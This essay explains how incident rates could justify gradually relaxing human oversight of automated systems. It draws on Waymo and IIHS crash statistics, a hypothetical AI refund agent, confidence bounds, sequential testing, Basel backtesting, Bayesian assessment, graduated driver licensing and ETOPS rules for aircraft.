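
For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over. Dividing the number of disengagements by miles driven gives a rate, but the company judges which takeovers safety required. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, the company might later simulate the scene, conclude that the car would have stopped anyway, and leave the event out. Suppose two companies with identical cars each had 100 takeovers in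 100,000 miles. If one judged 10 necessary and the other judged 50 necessary, the second company's reported rate would be five times higher.

Disengagements are a form of human override, so they also depend on how cautious the drivers are. The measure largely disappears once a company removes the driver, because nobody is at the wheel to take over.

Counting crashes leaves less to the company's judgment, and researchers can compare the results with crashes by human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes involving any reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% lower. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower, which works out to three crashes where human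 drivers would have had 58. Even if luck kept that number down, the upper confidence bound for three crashes is only about eight.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. For the benchmark, it uses police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32% of them. This correction makes the reduction larger, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

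A mismatch in units could cause a larger error. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If a researcher compared the company's rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3, robotaxis that drove exactly as well as people would seem to crash nearly twice as often.

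The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), starting with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, under manual control, not really crashes or too poorly described left 736. The researchers then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. They still counted a crash against the automation if a human supervisor had taken over at the last moment to try to avoid it, so a late takeover could not keep a crash off the automation's record.

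Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That was 68% below the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The two comparisons give results in the same direction but differ a good deal by city.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
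|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in one comparison and nearly the smallest in the other. The studies cover different years and crashes. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to the streets its cars use, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure for San Francisco may partly reflect inconsistency over which crashes are police-reportable. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this is subjective, although here the three researchers decided, not the company.

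Other criticisms concern what the figures leave out. Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. The cars also often drive empty, which may lower the injury figures because fewer people are aboard to be hurt. But airbag deployments probably depend less on the number of people aboard, and they fell by as much as injuries did. Waymo also leaves out crashes that its cars may have helped to cause without touching anyone. Police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that appear uninvolved, so the comparison is fair, but neither rate includes that kind of harm.

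Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers are far too low a bar. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would find it hard to build a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. IIHS had the same problem with two of Waymo's competitors. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but could not calculate a rate for either company because neither published its mileage.

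Definitions can also change partway through a record. Until June 2025, the federal rules required reports of trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Higher damage thresholds then excluded many such events, so a rate based on all reported crashes would have fallen that summer even if the cars drove as before. Waymo's injury and airbag figures largely avoid this problem.

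Before release, Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide when a car can go without a driver. It then uses these crash rates, the best-known incident rates for an AI system, to check whether that decision was sound. An earned-autonomy rule would instead rely on the incident rate to make the decision.

### One rate or many

Waymo's overall reduction of 82% depends on where its cars drive. If all the miles had been in Los Angeles, the same cars would have had a reduction of 65%. The IIHS average of 68% also depends on location, since it includes Austin, where the cars did no better than people, though the data there are too limited for a firm conclusion.

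Pooling can hide a more serious problem at the refund shop. Suppose 9,800 of the month's refunds are ordinary returns, of which four are wrong, and 200 are disputes over damaged goods, of which eight are wrong. The pooled error rate is still 0.12%, well below the threshold. But the rate is 0.04% for ordinary returns and 4% for disputes, so a rule based on the pooled rate would let the agent settle disputes with little oversight.

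The pooled rate also changes when the mix of work changes. If disputes rose to 1,000 of the 10,000 refunds after a bad batch of products, the agent would make about 44 mistakes and its rate would rise to 0.44%. The shop would withdraw the reduced oversight, although the agent was no worse at either job. A month with few disputes could restore it even if the agent had not improved. The shop could correct for this by calculating what the rate would have been with a fixed mix of work, much as Waymo weights its benchmark by location, which would make months comparable, although the result would still be an average.

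Separate rates solve the problem for ordinary returns, which are numerous enough to judge every month, but there are too few disputes to do the same. A month of 200 disputes without an incident would still leave an upper confidence bound of about 1.5%. Getting the bound below 0.2% would take about 1,500 disputes without an incident, or more than seven months. Splitting disputes further, by product or by customer, would leave even fewer cases in each group. Statisticians sometimes handle small groups by partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. Here that would mean assuming that disputes resemble ordinary returns, which the shop has good reason to doubt.

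EU payments law rules out separate rates, but the shop can use them safely if a good record on ordinary returns relaxes oversight only of ordinary returns. To learn about disputes faster, it could also test the agent on old disputes that employees have already settled. A few years of archives might supply several thousand, though the agent's score would depend on whether the employees had settled them correctly.

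## Setting the threshold and the evidence needed to pass it

The refund shop has so far used a threshold of 0.2% without giving a reason. The threshold determines how much harm the rule tolerates and how long a record the agent needs before the shop can relax oversight. The second premise of the argument is that the record is long enough to bound the true incident rate. A record that is long enough for a threshold of 0.2% may be far too short for one of 0.0002%.

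### Where the number comes from

The shop could start with its own staff's error rate. If employees get 0.5% of refunds wrong when they do the whole job themselves, it seems fair to require the agent to do no worse. Debates about self-driving cars often start with human performance too. In the United States, about one person dies per 100 million miles driven, and proposed targets for automated cars range from that rate to a thousandth of it.

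A threshold set at the human error rate is easy to defend to customers, who already experience that rate. But it averages over careful and careless workers, and it doesn't account for volume. An agent that matches the staff's 0.5% error rate while handling ten times as many refunds will make ten times as many mistakes.

The shop could instead work backwards from the total harm it is willing to accept:

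total harm = incident rate × exposure × severity

If the owner will tolerate $800 a month in wrong refunds of $40 each, the system can make 20 in 10,000, which gives the 0.2% threshold. If volume triples, the threshold has to fall to about 0.07% to keep the total the same. Aviation regulators also start from a tolerable total when they set failure rates for software. They want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the working life of an aircraft type, and they translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recount in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). EU payments law accounts for severity by setting lower fraud limits for larger payments, but its limits don't tighten as a provider grows.

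The third method compares the cost of review with the losses it prevents. Let *c* be the cost of checking one refund, *L* the loss from a wrong one, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *p* the agent's error rate. A check saves *pdL* on average, so it pays for itself only if *pdL* is greater than *c*. The break-even error rate is therefore:

*p* = *c* ÷ (*dL*)

At the shop, a two-minute check costs $0.67, a wrong refund costs $40, and the employee catches 11 of every 12 errors. The break-even error rate is therefore about 1.8%, nine times the shop's threshold. The break-even rate is quite sensitive to these inputs.

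| Assumption | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.8% |
| The reviewer catches only half of the errors | 3.3% |
| A check takes 20 seconds | 0.3% |
| A wrong refund costs $400 | 0.18% |

An inattentive reviewer raises the break-even rate because checks that catch few problems have little value. This is as much a reason to improve review as to relax it.

The formula leaves out the protection full review gives against rare, large losses. Moving from full review to a random tenth would save the shop 300 hours, or $6,000, a month. Suppose the $400,000 surge of wrong refunds described earlier has a 1% chance of happening each month. The expected loss is $4,000, which leaves only $2,000 to set against ordinary errors and lowers the break-even rate to 0.6%. If the chance were 1.5%, full review would pay for itself even if the agent made no ordinary errors. But if the shop checked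 its sample every day and stopped the surge at $13,000, the break-even rate would return to about 1.8%. The shop can therefore set a higher threshold if it can restore full review quickly.

If the shop applies this method alone, it may never count the losses of underpaid customers. A company that balances only its own costs will choose too high a threshold wherever other people bear part of the harm. The 0.2% threshold can also cost the shop money. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, keeping full review would cost about $2,700 a month more than it saved. The owner may still prefer to pay that, but should know the figure when choosing the threshold.

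### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has handled *n* refunds without a mistake. If its true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*.

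By this formula, 250 refunds without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refunds without an error, or about 4,740 if there is one error.

| Errors found | Refunds needed for an upper bound of 0.1% | Measured error rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 0.021% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 0.048% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 0.059% |
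| 100 | 118,100 | 0.085% |

The last column shows how far below the threshold an agent's observed incident rate must be to pass. An agent with a short record must have almost no incidents, while one with a very long record can pass with a rate close to the threshold.

Bad agents pass short tests surprisingly often. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong has a 13% chance of processing 100 without an error. If the shop tested 100 agents this way, 90 with an error rate of 2% and 10 with a rate of 0.1%, about twelve of the bad ones and nine of the good ones would pass, so more than half of those that passed would be bad.

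That can happen because "95% confidence" in classical statistics means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have at most a 5% chance of occurring, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how common good agents are.

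Demanding a perfect record has the opposite problem: it fails too many good agents. If the threshold is 0.1% and the shop requires 3,000 refunds without an error, an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, will pass only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows some errors works better. With 10,000 refunds and a threshold of 0.2%, the shop can allow up to twelve errors. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% then passes in 79% of months, while one at the threshold passes in only 4%.

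So for refunds, the second premise is met within a month or two if errors are independent and the shop draws its conclusion only once.

### Errors that arrive together

Cases are often not independent of one another. Suppose refund requests come in groups of ten about the same fault in the same product, and the agent gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. A record of 3,000 correct refunds then contains only 300 separate tests, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

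Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A self-driving car may enter conditions that cause a string of mistakes, or one failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a run fails when the previous run has failed. An assessor who wrongly assumes that runs are independent can become far too confident, although in some scenarios the assumption is harmless.

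They found that in some cases a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few, which seems backwards. This is probably because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a clean record could also come from a system that fails rarely but in long streaks. The shop can protect itself by counting groups of related refunds instead of single refunds in both the numerator and the denominator of the incident rate, though it has to guess which refunds are related.

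Coarse records cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In its illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell the needless interventions from the missed ones. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. At the shop, a log should at least separate overpayments from underpayments.

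### Looking at the record more than once

If the shop checks its figures every month and relaxes oversight as soon as the agent passes, each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.2% has a 4% chance of passing in any one month, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in a year.

One remedy is to make each test harder. If the shop wants at most a 5% chance of a mistaken pass across twelve monthly tests, it can allow about 0.4% for each and pass the agent only if it makes eight or fewer errors in 10,000. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would then pass in about a third of months, so it would probably take a few months before its oversight was reduced.

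Sequential testing handles repeated checks of the record more efficiently. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the best-known method in the 1940s. The tester picks a good error rate and a bad one, here 0.1% and 0.3%, and keeps a running score of how much better the bad rate explains the record. The score starts at zero, falls by about 0.002 with each correct refund, and rises by about 1.1 with each wrong one. The rise is the natural logarithm of three, because a bad agent is three times as likely to make an error. The shop relaxes oversight if the score reaches −2.94 and refuses to if it reaches +2.94.

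With these limits, the chance of each mistake is about 5%, however often the shop checks the results. An agent with no errors passes after about 1,470 refunds, and each error adds about 550 more. An agent that makes three errors in the first 170 refunds fails. An agent whose true error rate is between the two rates could pass or fail. The method also assumes that nobody changes the agent during the test, which may be hard to guarantee.

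### The traffic-light test for banks

Bank regulators have used a threshold of this kind since the 1990s. Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and a bank with a good enough risk model may use it to calculate how much, instead of using the regulators' standard formula. Each day the model produces a "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception", and a bank with an accurate model should have two or three in a year of 250 trading days.

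The rules come from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) divides results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and the bank faces no penalty. Five to nine is yellow, and the bank's capital requirement normally rises with each further exception. Ten or more is red, where the requirement rises automatically and the bank may lose permission to use its model. Under the original rules, the bank multiplied the model's figure by 3 in the green zone, by 3.4 after five exceptions and by 4 in the red zone. The current version, *Internal models approach*, calls the yellow zone amber and uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2, so the maximum increase is still one third.

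The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities from which the following chances come.

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate gets a green result 44% of the time. Lowering the limit would fail more bad models but also more good ones. If a single exception were enough to fail, an accurate model would fail 92% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off would keep both kinds of mistake rare, so it added the middle zone, where the supervisor presumes that capital should rise unless the bank shows that its model is sound.

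These errors affect how much capital a bank must hold. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 99% of days needs a risk figure nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%. The increases in the multiplier roughly make up for the shortfall implied by the exceptions, so a bank with five exceptions holds extra capital because its model seems to cover only 98% of days.

The refund shop relaxes oversight only after the agent's upper confidence bound falls below the threshold, whereas the Basel test lets banks keep using their models until there is fairly strong evidence against them. Under the refund shop's rule, a bank would need 299 days without an exception to show that its exception rate was below 1%, so a year of trading data would never be enough. The Basel approach is tolerable partly because a supervisor examines the model before approving it and the bank holds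 capital in either case. An AI agent without similar safeguards has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

Two details of the Basel rules would also work well for AI systems. A day on which a bank cannot produce a loss figure or a risk figure counts as an exception, so the bank can't benefit from gaps in its records. Banks must also count exceptions twice, once using actual losses and once using the losses they would have had if the previous day's positions had stayed the same, and the higher count applies. The test still relies on figures that banks produce themselves.

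A sudden change in the markets can cause ten exceptions for one reason, and the Committee's 1996 document allows supervisors to treat these more leniently than ten separate failures. It limits this leniency to extraordinary circumstances, because a bank could otherwise explain away most of its bad years.

The Committee's standards take effect only when governments adopt them. In the EU, the latest version is part of a wider reform of trading-risk rules that was due to apply in full from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced changes that will last three years from that date. The banking association AFME (2026) said the changes bring in the new rules on time and use a separate multiplier to offset any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three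 years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called the same act a delay, and noted in June that EU governments or the European Parliament could veto it within six months.

Few banks seem eager to earn the right to use their own models under the new rules. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the rules, both chose the standard formula. The EU's temporary relief has done little to change banks' minds, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). Nobody will apply for a privilege that takes more work to earn than it saves, and a company could easily design an earned-autonomy rule with the same defect.

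### Harms too rare to test for

Under the bound of 3 ÷ *n*, a very low threshold takes a great deal of incident-free operation to pass. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, for 95% confidence. By their estimate, reported in Strigini (2021), a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

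Waymo's driverless cars had nearly covered that distance by the end of June 2026. But one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a company that redesigns its software after a death may have to restart the count. Even without a death, the total combines miles from many versions of the software, although the calculation assumes only one.

By the same arithmetic, showing that aircraft software fails catastrophically no more than once per billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft in the air continuously. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot verify such "ultra-high" requirements, since a system could be much worse than required and still pass any feasible test.

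Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence that software makers followed demanding development practices, rather than asking for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for good development practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. The systems involved are usually only one of several layers of protection, so none has to meet an extreme reliability target alone. An AI company could similarly put simple limits around an agent, such as a cap on payments, and set a less demanding threshold for the agent's own record.

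### Combining a record with what people knew before

Unlike the classical calculation, Bayesian inference uses what people knew about a system before it began operating. The assessor starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer.

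Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires much less from the assessor, who states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than this". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Any other prior that fits would justify at least as much confidence.

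Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate is at or below a demanding goal *ε*, and wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit *b*. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just does so, and a system that misses it has a rate just above *b*. After *n* cases without a failure, the odds that the rate is acceptable are then approximately:

[*θ* ÷ (1 − *θ*)] × e^(*n*(*b* − *ε*))

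Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem with a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident of the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, slightly more than double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor with 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million such miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

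The refund shop could use the method too. If tests on old cases made the shop 90% confident that the agent's error rate was at most 0.02%, about 415 error-free refunds would give it 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.2%, instead of the 1,500 that the classical bound requires. If the tests made the shop only 10% confident, it would need nearly 2,900.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, and priors can be wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where advance assessments went badly wrong. Even a small doubt can dominate the result. In an example by Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure that a system's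 chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but allows a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

If the statement above is the only prior knowledge, conservative inference can't support a claim stricter than the original goal, however long the system runs without failure. A strong prior is harder to defend for a machine learning system because developers can't verify such a system the way they verify conventional software. Simple safety devices around the system may deserve more confidence.

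### Growing the exposure a stage at a time

It may be possible to show that a system is safe enough for the next month even when nobody can show that it is safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains aircraft certification this way. Tests before certification might include about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. No test programme could support a prediction for that many flights. But at first the regulator only needs confidence in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and their safe operation then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

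Bishop and colleagues turned this idea, which they call confidence bootstrapping, into a method for deciding how fast a fleet can grow. In its simplest form, the assessor gives a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it has one, each journey carries an unknown probability *q* of a mishap. After *N* journeys without a mishap, the chance that the next *M* will also be free of mishaps is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of:

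[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*N* + *M*)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*N*]

A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have been detected already, and one that causes them extremely rarely will probably not cause any during the next stage. The worst case is a fault with a mishap rate between these extremes. How far ahead the assessor can predict depends on the ratio of future to past operation.

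| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A record adds a lot to predictions over short periods, but almost nothing to predictions over a period 100 times as long as the record, because anyone making those needs to have been 95% confident before the record began.

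In one of their examples, a company has 80% prior confidence in its self-driving test vehicles and wants 90% confidence that each stage of testing will pass without a mishap. These figures let it plan for three times as much operation as it has already completed. It runs one vehicle for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without a mishap, they justify another 39, so the nine vehicles can continue for a little over four months. But the 10% risk applies to each stage, so the chance of a mishap over the whole rollout could approach 20%, the company's initial doubt about the vehicles.

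Faster growth uses up the allowance sooner. If the ratio is five and the fleet stays the same size, a year of safe driving supports five more years. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and the same year supports only about a year and a half. At that rate, five years of safe driving would support another 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point would cut this to 5.8. A company can increase an AI agent's workload far faster than a factory can build cars, so the company could use up the allowance in an afternoon unless the rule limits the number of tasks as well as the time.

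The method depends on several conditions. The system and its use must stay the same, or the assessor must show that no change made it less safe. Past cases must resemble future ones, so summer driving can't support predictions about winter driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to give partial credit for experience in a different setting. Mishaps must also be roughly independent of each other. The most difficult condition for AI is that the simplest version of the method requires a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as factories, but not for complex driving software. An assessor can instead rely on a very low failure rate, but then needs new evidence to support an even lower rate as exposure grows.

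A single mishap destroys the confidence entirely, since it proves that a fault exists. That reaction is sensible early on, because if the target is one mishap in 100 million kilometres, a mishap in the first 100,000 is a very bad sign. Later it becomes too harsh, because even a system that meets its target will eventually have a mishap. A system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of one within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. Bishop and colleagues left for later work the question of how to assess a system that has had a mishap, but too few to calculate a reliable rate.

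### Catastrophes that have never happened

Suppose an AI agent completes 12 million tasks in a year without a catastrophe. The 95% upper bound on its catastrophe rate is one in four million tasks, and at that rate it would cause three catastrophes the following year if it did the same amount of work. A clean record of any length leaves open a rate that would produce about three incidents over the next period of equal size. Three wrong refunds are tolerable for the shop, but three disasters that each killed thousands of people would not be, and people would be exposed to that risk while a longer record was collected.

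Bootstrapping reduces the number of chances a system has to fail, but it doesn't limit the damage from one failure. A 5% chance of a crash may be acceptable while nine cars are on the road, but no sensible regulator would accept a 5% chance of a mass-casualty event to reach the next stage. Some failures may also occur only at scale, such as when thousands of copies of an agent react to the same false signal together, and a small pilot wouldn't reveal them.

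Counting near misses instead helps only if their connection to the catastrophe is known, and that is hardest to establish for a catastrophe that has never happened. An €8,000 refund blocked by a payment limit is some evidence about the chance of an €8,000 loss, but very little about the chance that an agent will help someone make a biological weapon. For harms of that kind, the second premise fails, and a low incident rate cannot by itself justify less oversight.

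## Relaxing oversight in steps, from driving licences to AI prescribing

Once a system's record is good enough, an organisation still has to decide which oversight to relax and by how much. The argument's third premise is that people can reduce oversight and restore it before great harm is done. That is easier if each relaxation is small and the people in charge can still see what the system is doing afterwards.

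The refund shop could relax its oversight in four different ways.

| What changes | Example at the shop | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent checks | An employee approves a random tenth of refunds and the rest go straight out | Any chance to stop errors in the other nine tenths, and most of its data |
| Later checks | Every refund goes out at once and an employee reads them all the next morning | The chance to stop an error, though it still finds out |
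| Wider scope | The agent starts settling disputes over damaged goods | A relevant record, since the old one covers only ordinary returns |
| Higher stakes | The limit on a refund rises from $200 to $2,000 | The old cap on what one error can cost |

The shop's plan to go from checking every refund to checking a random tenth would let through about eleven times as many errors. Under full review, an employee catches eleven of the twelve errors in 10,000 refunds, so one wrong refund a month gets through. With a tenth checked, about eleven would. If the owner wanted that number to no more than double at each step, the shop could cut checks from 100% only to 91%, then to 73% and then to 36%. Such small steps wouldn't be worth the trouble for $40 refunds, but they might be for a system that prescribes medicine.

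The order of the steps matters too. If the shop first delays its checks and only later reduces their number, it keeps a complete record during the first stage of reduced oversight, when it most needs one. But it saves no labour until the second stage.

### Learner, restricted and full licences

Graduated driver licensing, which New Zealand introduced in 1987 and American states adopted from the mid-1990s, mostly works by widening the scope of what a new driver may do. A learner may drive only with an experienced adult in the car. After a minimum period and a road test, a restricted licence lets the new driver drive unsupervised, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence lifts those limits.

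Some places add a condition about the driver's record. In North Carolina, a teenager must go six months without a conviction for a moving violation before moving up a stage. That makes the scheme a form of earned autonomy, but a weak one, because a driver still advances on time if no police officer sees their offences.

The best-known evaluation is *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* by Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011). They compared quarterly fatal crash rates in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007, adjusting for other differences between states and periods. The table shows how rates under stronger programmes, which restricted both night driving and young passengers, differed from rates without such a programme.

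| Driver's age | Difference in fatal crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 together | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Over all four ages, the study could not rule out that the programmes had no effect on fatal crashes, even though the results for 16-year-olds alone looked like a large success. One possible reason is that some teenagers wait until 18, when the restrictions no longer apply in many states, and then start driving alone with no graduated stage. Another is that teenagers who spend longer under supervision get less practice at the decisions they will later make alone. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured crashes per head of population, so part of the fall at 16 reflects fewer 16-year-olds on the road.

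A more favourable Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that crashes per head among 16-year-olds fell by a median of about 15% in the first year of a programme. Again, one would expect the largest benefit at that age.

These schemes combine waiting periods, restrictions and a requirement for a clean driving record, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Waiting makes drivers older and more practised. Restrictions keep them away from the most dangerous trips, and *Graduated Licensing Laws and Fatal Crashes of Teenage Drivers* (McCartt and colleagues, 2010) found lower fatal crash rates where states licensed people later and limited night driving and passengers more tightly. The clean-record requirement has the least support. Masten and his co-authors sorted programmes by their restrictions, not by whether drivers needed a clean record to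 advance, so their results don't show whether that condition saves lives. States also tend to adopt several measures at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

A supervised period would also improve an AI agent less than a teenage driver. The teenager gets better with practice, whereas a model whose developer doesn't retrain it will make the same mistakes in its sixth month as in its first. Six months of supervision can still show how good the agent is.

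Risk rises sharply when new drivers move from supervised to solo driving. Gershon and colleagues (2018) fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. The rate of crashes and near misses was about eight times higher in the first three months of driving alone than in the last three months with an adult. The restricted stage exists because a clean record as a learner is a poor guide to how safely someone will drive alone.

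Penalty points extend the idea to people who already have a full licence. In Great Britain, a court will normally disqualify a driver who collects 12 points within three years, and a speeding offence carries at least three. New drivers who reach six points in their first two years lose their licence and have to retake both tests as learners. Unlike a simple count, points weight incidents by seriousness. But they aren't adjusted for exposure, so somebody who drives 30,000 miles a year has the same allowance as somebody who drives 3,000.

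Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño (2012) pooled evaluations of points systems from around the world and found that accidents, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15 to 20%. The effect wore off in less than 18 months. A likely explanation is that drivers at first overestimate how often the police will catch them. If so, how well the threat of losing a licence works in the long run depends on how often the police actually catch offenders.

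### How twin-engine aircraft earned the oceans

In aviation, regulators tied each step directly to an incident rate. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport at the speed they could manage on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and the rule limited how long a crew would have to depend on the remaining engine. Jet engines were far more reliable, and from 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines fly farther from airports under a scheme called ETOPS (extended-range operations with twin-engine aircraft).

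The incident is an in-flight engine shutdown, and the exposure is engine hours across the world's fleet of that aircraft and engine. A manufacturer relying on service experience normally needs 250,000 engine hours. The permitted shutdown rate falls as the distance grows. The last column below shows the risk of losing both engines for unrelated reasons, with the first step set to 1.

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Relative risk of losing both engines |
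|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (330 in this example) | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The risk of losing both engines is the chance that one stops, multiplied by the chance that the other stops before the aircraft lands. Both chances depend on the shutdown rate *r*, and the second also depends on the diversion time *T*, so for flights of equal length the risk is proportional to *r*²*T*. On a seven-hour flight at the first step, it is about 1 in 14 million. At 180 minutes, the longer diversion raises the risk by half, but the stricter limit on the shutdown rate cuts it by 84%. Each step therefore lowers the risk, provided the fleet meets its new threshold.

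Airlines also had to earn their own permission. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. It also had to show that its maintenance was good enough.

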